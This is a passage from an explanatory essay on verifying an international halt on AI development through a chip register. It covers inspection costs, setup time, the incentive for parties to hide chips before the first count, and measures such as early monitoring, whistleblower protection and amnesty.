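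The cost of inspections depends mainly on how small a cluster the parties want to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these data centres contain few or no AI chips, which is another reason to register chips instead of buildings. If 1,000 sites each needed ten inspectors at $200,000 a year, inspections would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.2% of what companies were spending annually on AI chips and data centres in 2026. The burden would be much heavier for universities and small companies, whose clusters might have to move. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that near-term research and government policy could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

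The time needed to set up a chip register may matter more than its cost. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its standard inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s. If two powers began designing a register only after signing a halt, they could spend much of the halt arguing about it.

The most serious objection to a register is that a party can gain by hiding chips before the first count. Later tallies would leave those chips out, and random checks would not find them. If each side's cap depended on its declared holdings, a party could also gain by listing chips it did not have, but inspectors would easily catch this by asking to see them. Hidden chips are far harder to detect, so the register would be least reliable under a cap that required large cuts, which would give parties the most reason to hide chips.

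Scher and colleagues propose starting early to reduce the opportunity to hide chips. Before the agreement takes effect, authorities should be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and intelligence agencies should have their own estimates of the other side's stock. On the first day, inspectors would go to the largest sites to stop anyone from removing chips. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would help, because even a secret state project needs many people to build and run it. Offering not to prosecute owners of smuggled chips who come forward would bring in some of the remaining chips.

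These measures work better against companies than against a government determined to hide chips, because it can threaten whistleblowers and falsify its domestic records. Koopmanschap and Barten view chip tracking favourably but do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

If tracking works, the search for hidden chips should eventually end, because new chips can no longer reach hidden sites and the existing stock can only shrink as chips fail. But the owner could make the stock last by keeping most of it switched off. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, 10,000 chips hidden before the first count could do as much after two years as 90,000 could have done on the day of the count. Inspectors would therefore have to keep looking for hidden chips long after the register seemed complete.
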